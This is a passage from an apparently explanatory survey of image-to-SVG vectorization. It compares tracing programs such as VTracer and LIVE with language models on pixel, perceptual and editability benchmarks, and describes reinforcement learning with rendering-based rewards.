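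According to IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026), all eight copies ended with a lower score than they had reached earlier. This is weak evidence of decline, because the last of twenty or more versions is unlikely to be the best even for a steady painter. The individual runs are better evidence. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its Mona Lisa 22 times, and its score peaked at about the fifth review and declined over the next 17. Claude Fable 5 reviewed its copy of the same painting 27 times, and its score barely changed after the fifth.

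These models had an eraser and could stop, but they show the same early peak as those in EASEL, so the lack of a way to stop can't fully explain the pattern. SSIM may still exaggerate the decline, because it can penalise a model for adding eyes and a mouth a few pixels out of place, even if a person would call the face more complete. TryAI presents such runs as fuzzy tasks, not objective tests of capability.

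*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) had 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra, turn given shapes into original drawings. The models seldom revised their work, even though they received the canvas after every turn. People rated the drawings for creativity, with no reference image to match, so the result applies to how newer models use feedback, not to how well they copy.

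## Turning pictures into vector drawings: tracing programs and language models

People usually want the file of a vector drawing as well as the picture, unlike an EASEL painting, whose individual strokes aren't needed once it is finished. An SVG drawing can be enlarged without blurring, and its colours, words and lines can be edited later. But often only a screenshot or a PNG survives. In *VFIG*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a frequent problem with technical diagrams and consider redrawing them by hand too expensive to be practical. Software can try to rebuild the SVG file from the picture, a task known as vectorization or image-to-SVG. Researchers mostly score the result as they would in any other reproduction task.

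### One icon, two files

Take an icon of 100 by 100 pixels that shows a black disc with a white letter T on it. A language model that accepts images could copy it with two lines of SVG:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="black"/>
<text x="50" y="70" font-size="53" text-anchor="middle" fill="white">T</text>
```

A tracing program does not recognise discs or letters. It follows the borders between regions of different colour, and at its best it would write this:

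```
<path fill="black" d="M50 10 C72.1 10 90 27.9 90 50 C90 72.1 72.1 90 50 90
  C27.9 90 10 72.1 10 50 C10 27.9 27.9 10 50 10 Z"/>
<path fill="white" d="M34 32 H66 V40 H54 V70 H46 V40 H34 Z"/>
```

A path is an outline built from segments. M sets the starting point, C draws a curve, H and V draw horizontal and vertical lines, and Z closes the outline. The curves are Bézier curves, like the path of an EASEL stroke, but each has two control points. The four curves in the first path stay within 0.02 pixels of a true circle, so the two discs look identical.

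The first file is easier to edit. Turning its T into a P means replacing a single character. The second file stores the T only as an outline with eight corners, so a P needs a new outline.

Pixel scores can easily favour the tracing program's file. If the language model places the whole icon 2 pixels too far to the right, about 472 of the 10,000 pixels are wrong, which gives an MSE of 0.047. The tracing program takes its outlines from the reference image, so its error is close to zero. The `text` element can add to the language model's error, because the rendering program draws the T in whatever font is available.

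In *StarVector*, Rodriguez, Puri and colleagues (2023) show the same contrast with real output. They trained a language model, also called StarVector, on about two million SVG files to write SVG code from images. On simple pictures of circles, rectangles and polygons, the model wrote one element for each shape. The tracing program VTracer wrote so many paths that the paper prints only the first lines of its files.

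### How tracing programs work

VTracer works in four steps, according to the review *Image Vectorization* (Dziuba, Jarsky and colleagues, 2023). It groups the pixels into clusters, follows the border of each cluster as a staircase of pixel edges, simplifies the staircase into a polygon, and fits smooth curves to the polygon. This took about a tenth of a second per image in the StarVector tests. Two older programs, Potrace and AutoTrace, also trace borders. Potrace's output in those tests was sharper but in a single colour.

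Two other methods, DiffVG and LIVE, start with shapes and adjust them to fit the picture. DiffVG places a fixed number of random curves on the canvas and renders them. It then calculates how moving each control point would change the pixel error, moves the points to reduce it, and repeats. LIVE adds closed shapes a few at a time where the copy is worst. It also gives extra weight to pixels near an outline, because under plain MSE a shape tends to take on the average colour of everything it covers, which is the single colour with the lowest error.

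DiffVG and LIVE therefore directly minimize a version of the pixel error, measured against the same image that the benchmark uses to score them. Their high pixel scores are unsurprising, like those of the painting program at the top of EASEL's scale.

Adding shapes improves the score. In the StarVector tests, LIVE's MSE fell from 0.013 with 5 paths to 0.003 with 60, though the time per image rose from about 3 minutes to more than 23. None of the image measures penalizes the extra paths. In an extreme example from a review by Dziuba and colleagues, Mang2Vec, a program for vectorizing Japanese comics, used 3,065 paths to copy a picture of a burger whose original had 62, and 16,600 to copy a dragon whose original had 25. The review therefore lists simplicity as a separate criterion from similarity, since fewer shapes make a file quicker to load and easier for a designer to edit.

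Tracing programs use more points than they need even for single outlines. In *AnchorFlow*, Jiang, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran three tracers on 2,400 clean outlines from icons, fonts and other graphics. They counted the anchors, the points where one segment ends and the next begins, and used intersection over union to measure how well the filled areas matched the originals. AutoTrace averaged 13 anchors per outline, Potrace 18 and VTracer 37. VTracer matched the originals slightly less well (97.7%) than AutoTrace (98.1%) or Potrace (99.2%).

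### Tracers against general models on 500 difficult images

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the best-documented comparison of the two approaches in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*. To build their 500-image test set, SVG-Stack-Hard, they took SVG files published on GitHub and discarded those that were broken, had white backgrounds, had little variety of colour, or were shorter than 500 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). They then grouped the rest by appearance, sampled from every group and checked the selection by hand. Removing sparse drawings on white should lower the floor score.

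The table shows the tracing methods and the stronger general models of the time. All four scores are multiplied by 100, so LIVE's MSE of 2.22 corresponds to 0.0222 in the units of the icon example. The general models had no special training for the task.

| Method | MSE (lower is better) | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | DINO similarity | Code length compared with the original, in tokens | Seconds per image |
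|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 2.22 | 88.11 | 7.23 | 93.45 | 18,300 longer | 1,243 |
| VTracer | 4.25 | 87.94 | 11.66 | 95.75 | 12,900 longer | under 1 |
| AutoTrace | 4.71 | 87.44 | 10.71 | 95.68 | 99,700 longer | under 1 |
| DiffVG | 6.64 | 81.23 | 20.5 | 86.12 | 19,700 longer | 31 |
| Potrace | 8.15 | 77.28 | 19.10 | 89.23 | 7,300 longer | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 16.92 | 66.91 | 27.55 | 89.00 | 1,300 shorter | 60 |
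| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.73 | 69.33 | 28.42 | 79.80 | 1,400 shorter | 62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.31 | 60.21 | 32.10 | 86.53 | 1,100 shorter | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.67 | 59.26 | 31.75 | 85.61 | 1,300 shorter | 61 |

The tracers' lead on MSE and SSIM is unsurprising. Their lead on LPIPS and DINO similarity matters more, because researchers often turn to those measures when they distrust pixel scores. On LPIPS, even the weakest tracer, DiffVG, is well ahead of GPT-4o, the best general model. On DINO similarity, VTracer, AutoTrace and LIVE beat every general model by more than 4 points, Potrace scores just above GPT-4o, and only DiffVG scores below it. Neither measure can distinguish a good tracing from a drawing made of circles and text, because both, like all measures of this kind, start from the rendered image.

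Code length does separate the tracers from the general models, since every tracer wrote thousands of tokens more than the original file contained and every general model wrote fewer. LIVE and DiffVG draw a fixed number of paths, so their files are about equally long whatever the picture. Their figures here match the total lengths that the StarVector paper gives for them on other test sets, so they may be total lengths rather than differences from the original file. Subtracting the original file's length would change them only slightly.

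A short file is not necessarily a well-organised one, however. The general models' files were shorter than the originals and their pictures were much less accurate, so some of the saving may come from details that they left out. An SVG file with nothing in it would be the shortest of all. Length is useful evidence only for copies that already look right, which in 2025 excluded most of what general models drew. (When Rodriguez and colleagues went on to train a small open model with rendered similarity as part of the reward, it drew level with VTracer on MSE and SSIM.)

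The gap between tracing programs and language models is wider for simpler pictures. On a test set of single letters from fonts, Potrace had an MSE of 0.20 and an SSIM of 98.8, compared with 16.60 and 73.88 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models tested. Tracing doesn't lose any shape types here either, because the original files contain only paths, so the remaining question is how compactly a program draws each letter.

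### Which copies people preferred

The StarVector paper includes the main human study of this question. Thirty people from varied backgrounds made 1,948 judgments comparing drawings by the larger StarVector model with drawings by LIVE, AutoTrace and VTracer. Participants saw the samples in random order and weren't shown which method had made each drawing. The organisers screened participants for conflicts of interest, and none of the paper's key authors took part.

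People strongly preferred StarVector's drawings on every type of image, most of all on diagrams. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to StarVector's sharp, well-defined shapes and its use of SVG's basic elements. The tracers tended to turn small print and closely spaced details into blobs. Viewers probably notice mostly the visible results of using the right element, such as a straight edge or a readable word.

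The paper then tests which scores predict these choices, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. The correlation is 1 when the orders agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The paper reports correlations of 0.0596 and −0.1002 for MSE, and −0.6193 and 0.6214 for DINO similarity.

The paper does not define the two values in each pair. Most likely, one compares people's votes with the score of StarVector's drawing, and the other compares the same votes with the score of its rival's drawing. A vote for one drawing is a vote against the other, so a measure that matches people's choices should give two values of similar size and opposite sign. DINO similarity does, with both values about 0.62 in size. The two values for MSE are close to zero, so a drawing's pixel error would have been almost no help in predicting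 whether people liked it. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.7577 between the gap in two drawings' DINO scores and the gap in their human ratings.

This supports DINO similarity over MSE as a predictor of which drawings people prefer, with two reservations. StarVector drew each picture five times, and the researchers kept the version with the highest DINO similarity to the reference image. That is a reasonable way to use the model, since the reference image is always available, but it means StarVector's drawings had already been selected for DINO similarity before the comparison. The study also compared tracers with only one specialised model, so it doesn't show how people would rate a general model's drawings.

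A later study by He and colleagues suggests that the results depend heavily on that setup. They ran the same StarVector model with its default settings on almost the same set of diagrams, and only 54.3% of its files rendered. Its SSIM was 67.7, compared with 89.0 in the original paper, and two vision-language judges graded it below VTracer. The human study shows that people like clean shapes when the model manages to draw them, but StarVector often fails to do so.

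### When tracing is the right answer

Many people who vectorize an image never edit the result. A shop printing a logo on a large banner, or someone enlarging a scanned signature, needs outlines that stay sharp at the larger size. For them the best copy is the one that looks most like the original. Pixel error, SSIM and LPIPS all measure something close to that, so tracers' high scores are justified for these uses.

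Tracing has practical advantages too. VTracer finished in under a second on SVG-Stack-Hard, where GPT-4o took a minute. It works without training on pictures of a particular type, and in tests by He and colleagues, 99.7% to 100% of its files rendered, compared with 90.2% to 94.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The StarVector paper itself recommends image-processing methods where speed is critical, and notes that LIVE can copy natural images, which StarVector can't.

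Tracing is a weaker choice when the reference image has faults, because a tracer copies those too. Jiang and colleagues reduced the resolution of their outlines and shifted the edges slightly, as scanning or resizing might. This raised Potrace's average from 18 to 61 anchors per outline and VTracer's from 37 to 97, though the filled areas still matched the clean originals by more than 96%.

A rough pencil sketch is the extreme case. Someone who sketches a wobbly circle usually means a circle, but a faithful tracing would preserve the wobble. For this reason, *VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates turning hand-drawn sketches into clean SVG code from ordinary vectorization, and compares the result with the finished drawing instead of the sketch.

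### Newer models and better tracers

General models have improved a good deal since GPT-4o. A study by He and colleagues compared four of them with VTracer on three sets of diagrams. The table shows results for the set from the StarVector paper, which contains 474 diagrams that people had published as SVG files. Embedding similarity here is the average of scores from three networks, DINO, CLIP and SigLIP. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, grades each rendering on whether the right elements are present, how they are laid out, whether the arrows connect properly, and how accurate the details are. "Clean code" is the share of a file's elements that are basic shapes such as rectangles, circles and lines.

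| Method | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | Embedding similarity | Judge's grade | Clean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTracer | 88.5 | 13.0 | 90.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.3 | 42.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 93.6 | 72.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | 24.5 | 95.0 | 87.9 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.7 | 31.1 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 66.9 |

VTracer is still far ahead on SSIM and LPIPS, but all four general models now beat it on embedding similarity. The same is true of the second set of diagrams. On the third, VTracer is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by a fraction of a point and behind the other three. This reverses the 2025 order, although the difference in test images may explain part of the change. Diagrams are full of text, which tracers handle badly, while SVG-Stack-Hard is more varied.

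He and colleagues introduced the judge to catch structural errors that barely affect SSIM, such as a misplaced arrow. Surprisingly, it ranks VTracer above Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, although VTracer's files contain only coloured patches, with no rectangles, lines or words. The judge is given only the rendering, so it counts a traced arrow as connected if the arrow reaches the right box in the picture. A judge of this kind can check the structure that a picture shows, but checking how the file is organised requires reading its code.

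Some newer general models also come close to tracers on appearance. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) calls GPT-5.4's image-to-SVG copies nearly faithful and reports an SSIM of 0.918 and an LPIPS of 0.098. Those scores fall within the range that VTracer reached on the three sets of diagrams, though the images were different. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 100 of their single outlines, a task in which knowing about circles and letters hardly helps. Its copies averaged a 97.8% match with the originals, about the same as VTracer on the full set of 2,400 but behind Potrace.

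Tracers now produce more compact files, which weakens code length as a test. AnchorFlow, built by Jiang and colleagues, learned where to put anchors from about 32,000 outlines in existing SVG files, mostly icons and emoji. On 100 emoji it used 176 anchors per picture and had an SSIM of 0.987, whereas AutoTrace used 6,262 anchors and had an SSIM of 0.948. In a small study, people also edited AnchorFlow's outlines faster than those of two other methods. Its files still consist only of paths, so a word in the picture is stored as outlines rather than text.

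Benchmark designers have begun to report several properties of the code together. *WildSVG* (2026), a test of SVG generation under realistic conditions, reports the difference in code length and the diversity of shape types alongside the usual similarity scores, and these measures can rank models differently. On its natural images, GPT-5 had a DINO similarity of 0.87 and a length difference of 6,448, while a much smaller model trained for SVG had a similarity of 0.74 and a length difference of 1,323. The smaller model also used more varied shapes. These counts don't show whether someone can change one part of the drawing without affecting the rest. *Same Pixels, Different Documents* (2026) sets out to measure that directly.

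## Identical appearance, different structure: testing whether a vector copy can be edited

A part-level edit changes one meaningful part of a drawing, such as the sails of a windmill, and leaves the rest alone. In the artist's own file, the sails usually form a group, a set of shapes the artist has linked so that one click selects them all. In a tracing program's copy, the same sails may be dozens of ungrouped patches. *Same Pixels, Different Documents* benchmarks 12 vectorization methods on 635 such edits from 93 drawings.

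### Setting and checking an edit

Each task applies one of four operations to a part of an original SVG file. "Move" shifts the part by 20 pixels, "delete" removes it, and "recolour" changes its fill. "Release" removes the part's clip, an outline that hides whatever lies outside it, so the hidden artwork becomes visible.

A program renders the original file, and the vectorization method receives only this picture. The program then performs the edit on the original file and renders the result, which becomes the target. The pixels where the two renderings differ by more than 8 out of 255 in any colour channel form the edited region. Finally, the program performs the same edit on the method's copy and checks three things:

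- Inside the edited region, the average colour error against the target is at most 24.
- Outside it, the edit has changed the copy by no more than 2 on average.
- The pixels that changed match the edited region: at least 85% of them lie inside it, and they cover at least 80% of it, with a tolerance of two pixels.

These ordinary pixel comparisons can detect differences in structure because the program edits the file before comparing. The researchers chose the thresholds before scoring any copy. On 76 sampled outcomes, a designer agreed with the program's verdict 82% of the time when judging leniently and 73% when judging strictly.

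To edit a part, a user also has to select it. Pass@k is the share of tasks for which some selection of at most k clicks passes all three checks, so k counts clicks, not attempts. Selecting a shape or an outermost group takes one click, and selecting a group nested inside another takes at least two. The program searches through the possible selections, which amounts to assuming that the user already knows what to click.

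For comparison, the benchmark includes an oracle, an idea from *Compositional SVG Generation via VLM-Driven Hierarchical Semantic Parsing* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The oracle gathers the pieces of a part automatically, with no limit on clicks. If a task passes with the oracle but fails with one click, the right pieces exist but a person would have to collect them. The oracle's pass rate can be lower than Pass@1 because it picks pieces greedily and sometimes misses a selection that the click search finds.

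### Damaging the file while keeping the picture

To test whether Pass@k responds to structure, the researchers altered, in seven ways, the files of 55 drawings they had made. Most of the alterations are barely visible. They discarded any altered drawing whose PSNR against the original fell below 30 dB.

| Change to the file | Median PSNR (dB) | Tasks passed with one click | Tasks passed by the oracle |
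|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | 96% |
| Flatten: remove groups, turn clips into plain shapes | 46.7 | 25% | 82% |
| Cut out: flatten, then remove everything hidden under opaque shapes | 34.2 | 9% | 40% |
| Split: divide each shape into two pieces of the same colour | 50.1 | 75% | 95% |
| Duplicate: lay an identical copy over each opaque shape | 34.4 | 68% | 24% |
| Colour jitter: change fills by at most one level per channel | 59.1 | 84% | 96% |
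| Subdivide: cut every curve segment into four | 43.5 | 84% | 94% |
| Extra anchors: add duplicate points at sharp corners | 99.0 | 84% | 96% |

A PSNR of 46.7 dB corresponds to a typical error of about one brightness level out of 255, which is too small to notice. Yet flattening cuts one-click success from 84% to 25%, because someone who wants to move the windmill's sails has to find and click every piece. The pieces survive, and the oracle still passes 96% of the move tasks and 99% of the delete tasks. Flattening also destroys the clips, so the drop in one-click success doesn't measure the value of groups alone.

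Cutting out does more harm because it removes geometry. If a boat sits on a sea and the file stores no sea underneath it, deleting the boat leaves a boat-shaped hole. Gathering the pieces can't fill the hole, so even the oracle passes only 40% of tasks.

Vectorization methods that work by matching pixels have no reason to restore such hidden geometry. For a shape with colour c that covers a fraction a of a pixel, the pixel's final colour is

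C = C_above + T · [a·c + (1 − a) · C_below]

C_below is the colour of everything under the shape, C_above is what the shapes on top contribute, and T is the product of (1 − aⱼ) over those upper shapes. If any shape on top is fully opaque, T is zero and the lower shape drops out of the formula. Changing the lower shape's geometry where it is covered doesn't affect the pixel error, so a program that learns from that error gets no information about the covered part.

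Splitting shapes in two mostly hurts edits to single shapes. Of the single-shape tasks that passed with one click before splitting, 56% still pass afterwards. Nearly all group tasks still pass, because the group keeps the halves together. Duplicating a shape leaves a second copy behind when someone moves or deletes the first. Recolouring should still work, because the upper copy hides the lower one.

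The last three changes don't affect which object a click selects or what lies beneath it, and every task that passed with one click before still passes. PSNR is misleading here because it is lower for subdividing the curves, which is harmless, than for flattening.

Extra anchor points are harmless only for the four operations in the test, none of which alters an outline. Jiang and colleagues had 18 people reshape outlines to match a target, with a limit of 90 seconds. In one task, shortening a shape, every starting file overlapped the target by about 49%. The median participant took 22 seconds and 6 actions with AnchorFlow's outline, but 74 seconds and more than 25 actions with AdaVec's. AdaVec used more than twice as many anchors as AnchorFlow in the researchers' tests on clean shapes.

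### Eight diagnostics for other kinds of trouble

The benchmark adds eight diagnostics to cover problems that the edit tasks miss.

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Why it matters to an editor |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant coverage | Share of painted pixels that keep their colour whichever single element one hides | Moving a shape may reveal another like it |
| Coincident edges | Share of visible colour boundaries that several outlines follow | Reshaping one edge means reshaping its neighbour too |
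| Micro-segments | Share of curve segments that are under 1.5 pixels long and meet another at a sharp turn | Bumpy outlines are awkward to adjust |
| Segment ratio | Curve segments compared with the original file | More points to handle |
| Palette ratio | Distinct fill colours compared with the original file | A change of colour scheme takes longer |
| Wand consistency | Whether selecting by colour picks up the same number of objects and the same area as in the original | Designers often select everything of one colour |
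| Line recovery | Share of the original's line pixels that the copy also draws as lines | A line stored as a filled outline is hard to thicken or bend |
| Black-and-white IoU | Overlap of the dark pixels | None directly, since this one measures appearance |

Wand consistency multiplies the ratio of object counts by a score for how well the covered areas match. If the original has 4 red objects and the copy has 40 that cover exactly the same area, the score is 4/40 × 1 = 0.1.

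The damage mostly changed the diagnostics as the researchers had predicted. For example, duplication raised median redundant coverage from 0.009 to 0.876, and extra anchors raised the micro-segment share from zero to 0.226. No single diagnostic predicts well which edits fail with one click. The best has an AUC of 0.72, meaning it ranks a random failure as worse than a random success 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

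### How vectorization methods rank

The table lists the nine configurations whose copies of the hand-made drawings averaged more than 20 dB. Ideogram Vector and Illustrator's Image Trace are commercial tools. SuperSVG is a neural network that predicts paths directly, O&R fits shapes and then drops the less important ones, and LayerPeeler separates a picture into layers before tracing them. The last column comes from a second set of 38 drawings, mostly emoji, chosen because they use clips.

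| Method | PSNR (dB) | One click | Two clicks | Oracle | One click, emoji set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | – | 84% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Ideogram Vector | 33.8 | 6% | 13% | 33% | 25% |
| SuperSVG | 30.0 | 1% | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| LIVE, 64 paths | 29.5 | 7% | 15% | 23% | 7% |
| Illustrator, abutting shapes | 28.3 | 5% | 17% | 33% | 23% |
| Illustrator, overlapping shapes | 27.4 | 6% | 20% | 33% | 28% |
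| O&R | 26.2 | 3% | 8% | 25% | 6% |
| LayerPeeler | 26.0 | 6% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| VTracer | 25.8 | 4% | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| LIVE, 8 paths | 23.0 | 6% | 9% | 9% | 10% |

Ideogram's copies score 8 dB higher in PSNR than VTracer's, but their one-click edit success rates are too close to tell which is better. SuperSVG has the second-highest PSNR and the lowest one-click success. Among these nine configurations, the rank correlation between PSNR and one-click success is −0.20 on the hand-made drawings and −0.12 on the emoji set, both close to zero. Across all 14 configurations the correlation is positive, probably because a copy that looks nothing like the original cannot pass any edit.

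Most of the difficulty comes from parts made of several shapes. Among tasks on the hand-made drawings that pass with the oracle, 87% of those on such parts fail with one click, compared with 40% of those on single shapes. Groups in the file help only if they match useful parts. Turning on Illustrator's automatic grouping raises its two-click success from 12% to 17%, but its one-click success only from 4% to 5%, because most of the groups are nested.

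Every method failed every release task. The researchers found no clip that hid a noticeable part of a shape in any of the 3,811 valid outputs, though 82% of the hand-made originals contain one. Line recovery was almost as poor, with a median of zero in 13 of the 14 configurations.

### What designers found when they edited the files

Three graphic designers edited originals and copies in Illustrator, with two minutes for each edit, and rated the effort from 1 to 5. They completed every edit on the originals. Of the three methods tested, SuperSVG had the highest PSNR, but the designers completed only 13% of the edits on its files in the first round, compared with 71% on LayerPeeler's. Effort rose with redundant coverage (rank correlation 0.74) and coincident edges (0.71), and fell with wand consistency (−0.62). Effort also rose with LPIPS, for which higher means less similar, so not every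 image measure shares PSNR's failure to reflect how easy a file is to edit.

The evidence for Pass@1 is thin. Only four of the method-made items in the study passed it, and the designers completed all four at the lowest effort rating. In the second round, they also completed 24 of 45 trials on items that had failed, with an average effort of 3.6. So an item that fails at one click is probably laborious to edit, but editing it is often still possible.

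The scores also depend on how the designer divides a picture into parts. Two designers redrew the same four pictures. In a picture of a bee, one drew a continuous body beneath the stripes and the other drew separate pieces of body between them, so deleting a stripe gives a different result in each file. The same VTracer copies passed 26% of the one-click tasks based on the first designer's files and 63% of those based on the second's. The ranking of methods changed much less, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two sets of tasks.

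### Copying the parts one at a time

Park and colleagues tried to fix the problem by dividing the picture before tracing it. A vision-language model lists the objects in the scene, and a segmentation program finds each object's pixels. Where one object hides another, the model estimates the hidden object's full outline, and an image generator fills in the missing area. VTracer then traces each object separately, and the system writes each as a named group.

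The team tested this on 203 drawings by deleting front objects and measuring the error in what remained. On the intact drawings, VTracer on its own had the lowest error, 0.0036 against 0.0049 for the new system. After the deletions, VTracer's error rose to 0.0400 and the new system's to 0.0210, even though VTracer had the oracle's help in choosing what to delete. Without the step that fills in hidden areas, the new system's error was 0.0307.

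In a small trial, two people completed all 30 edits on the system's files and 24 of 30 on VTracer's. Moving an object took them an average of 22 seconds with the system's files and 37 with VTracer's. But the system takes about four minutes and costs about 21 cents per picture, and its results depend heavily on the model that divides the scene. With GPT-5 in place of Gemini 3 Flash, the error after deletion rose to 0.0733, far worse than plain VTracer's, because GPT-5 often divided the picture into too few parts and sometimes did not divide it at all. The error on the whole picture was still only 0.0063. Nobody has published Pass@k results for this system, whose code was not public when the benchmark's researchers ran their tests.

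### Reading the structure from the code

Another option is to compare a copy's code with the original's. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SVGenius*, a benchmark of SVG tasks for language models, introduced the path-structure similarity score (PSS) for this purpose:

PSS = 0.6 · shape overlap + 0.4 · path agreement

Shape overlap is the intersection over union of the two whole drawings. To measure path agreement, a program pairs the paths in the two files so that their position, shape and colour match as closely as possible. It also compares the number of paths and their drawing order, since later paths cover earlier ones.

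PSS can reverse a ranking based on SSIM. On the hardest third of the icons, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 52.84 on SSIM and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 51.15, but their PSS scores are 1.52 and 15.47 out of 100. Most of the PSS gap may have little to do with code, since MSE, LPIPS and DINO similarity also favour Claude. Shape overlap alone can contribute 60 points, so Claude's drawings overlapped the originals by no more than about 26%. When drawings are this inaccurate, PSS is a poor measure of how well a model organises a file.

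PSS has a weakness when comparing copies that already look right. Suppose two professional designers draw the same bee with three stripes. One uses four shapes, a body and three stripes, and the other uses seven, with the body in four pieces. Whichever file is the reference, the other loses points for having a different number of paths and for paths without a good match, even though each file suits some edits better. PSS as Chen and colleagues describe it also takes no account of groups, so removing every group from a file would presumably not lower the score, but many one-click edits would stop working.

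The reference file may also be less well structured than the copy. Zhu, Deganutti and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Evaluation Metrics for SVG Generation via Leave-One-Out Analysis*, made more than 19,000 automatic edits to SVG files and measured how much of each change fell on the intended part. For complex designs, the figure was 0.80 for files written by Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.56 for the original files. Nearly all of those originals consisted only of paths, because export software had merged separate objects into one path to save space. *SemLayer* (2026) describes the same merging in typical icons from the web, which is where SVGenius gets its references. A model that writes one element per object would therefore lose points for not reproducing the merged paths.

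Zhu and colleagues' method needs no reference code. They remove each element in turn, see which pixels change, and calculate how far the element's effect is confined to a single object, a measure they call purity. Purity only weakly predicts whether individual edits succeed, with correlations of about 0.1, but it does rank the original files last. VTracer also scores 0.80 in their editing test, which, like the oracle, ignores the number of clicks.

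*Vector-Bench* (Gupta and Hebbar, 2026) uses a more tolerant comparison of code. Models have to repair damaged SVG files, and a program compares each result with a hidden correct file. The program treats different spellings of a colour as equal and ignores whether elements have been renamed. It compares the curves that a model was asked to repair by sampling 129 points along each, so the same curve passes whichever commands draw it. Of 1,360 answers, 32 passed. Only one answer matched the hidden file exactly, even after the program had standardised the notation, so a strict comparison would have rejected 31 acceptable repairs.

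Even this checker requires elements to keep their original order and nesting. That is reasonable for a repair, where the model starts from the original file and should leave most of it unchanged. But a model that copies a picture isn't given the original's order, and two shapes that don't touch can come in either order without affecting how the drawing looks or how easily someone can edit it.

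## Training models to draw with image similarity as the reward

In supervised training, a model learns to write SVG code from pairs of pictures and SVG files, and every token that differs from the reference file counts as an error. Since different files can produce the same picture, this method penalises harmless differences. It also treats a wrong digit that moves a shape by one pixel much like one that moves it off the canvas. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore added a stage in which the model learns from the similarity between its rendering and the reference image.

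DiffVG and LIVE use the rendered picture to adjust control points in small steps. This approach doesn't carry over to language models, because they choose one token after another from a fixed list and can't move slightly from one token towards another. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for each finished drawing.

### Sixty-four attempts at one picture

Rodriguez and colleagues call their method RLRF, short for reinforcement learning from rendering feedback. They first gave their models supervised training on 1.7 million pictures and files, then ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning. In each step, the following happens for every reference image:

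1. The model writes 64 SVG files, with enough randomness in its choice of tokens to make them differ.
2. A program renders each file, compares the rendering with the reference image and calculates a reward R.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the 64 files from each file's own reward. The result is the file's advantage.
4. The training algorithm makes the tokens in files with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in files with a negative advantage less probable. A limit on the change keeps any one step from altering the model too much.

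Researchers call this algorithm group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose a group has only four drawings, with rewards of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.6, so the model becomes more likely to write the files that earned 0.7 and 0.9 and less likely to write the other two. If all four rewards had been 0.5 higher, the update would have been the same. A high floor score is therefore harmless as long as every drawing in the group receives it.

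Each RLRF step covered 32 images with 64 attempts at each, producing 2,048 drawings. Results improved steadily as the researchers raised the number of attempts per image from 8 to 64. The supervised stage was essential. Without it, reinforcement learning reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's MSE only from 23.10 to 14.23 (multiplied by 100, like the other scores from this paper), while the two stages together brought it to about 4. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that a model without this grounding in SVG can't explore effectively.

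### What the reward measures

The RLRF reward is a weighted sum of several terms. For the pixel term, a program rescales each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gives values x̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ, and computes

R_pixel = 1 − (1/N) Σ (x̂ᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

It then limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying out the square shows what this measures. The average of x̂ᵢ² is 1, the average of ŷᵢ² is 1, and the average of x̂ᵢŷᵢ is the correlation ρ between the two images. The average squared difference is therefore 2 − 2ρ, and

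R_pixel = 2ρ − 1

A perfect copy has a correlation of 1 and gets 1. A copy with a correlation of 0.5 gets 0, and one with a correlation of zero or less gets −1. In the earlier black-line example, a copy 1 pixel out of place has a correlation of 0.49 and gets −0.02, while a copy 2 pixels out of place gets −1.

The rescaling removes one weakness of plain MSE, which can reward a model for drawing faintly when a line's position is uncertain. Fading a drawing towards its mean colour doesn't change the correlation. A pale grey copy of a black line drawing therefore gets the full reward from this term if every line is in the right place, and only the other terms can correct its contrast.

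A rendering in a single colour has no variance, so the formula divides by zero. Programmers usually prevent this by adding a tiny constant to the divisor. That would turn the blank rendering into zeros and give it a reward of 0, more than any drawing with a correlation below one half. *IR4RL* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) reuses the RLRF pixel term but removes this advantage by setting the reward of a blank drawing to −1.

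RLRF also applies the pixel term to edge maps. It detects the edges in both images, then thickens and blurs them, so an outline a few pixels out of place still earns partial credit, which plain edge IoU would not give. Another term applies DreamSim to the full images and their edge maps. The paper gives this term as 1 − 2 · sim, which rewards similar images only if "sim" means DreamSim's distance, one minus the cosine similarity. On that reading, the term equals 2 · cosine − 1, the same form as the pixel term.

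The last term concerns the length of the code in tokens, L, compared with the length of the original file, L₀:

R_length = 1 − (max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀)²

A file up to half the original's length gets the full 1, one as long as the original gets 0.75, and one 1.5 times as long gets 0. This length score is the only part of the reward that needs the original SVG file, since the other parts use the picture.

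### Before and after training

The table shows the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model after supervised training and after reinforcement learning. The model had not trained on emoji, fonts or icons from the last three test sets.

| Test set | MSE (lower is better) | SSIM | DINO similarity | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-Stack-Hard | 8.60 → 4.01 | 79.40 → 89.18 | 93.00 → 96.31 | 16.58 → 9.74 |
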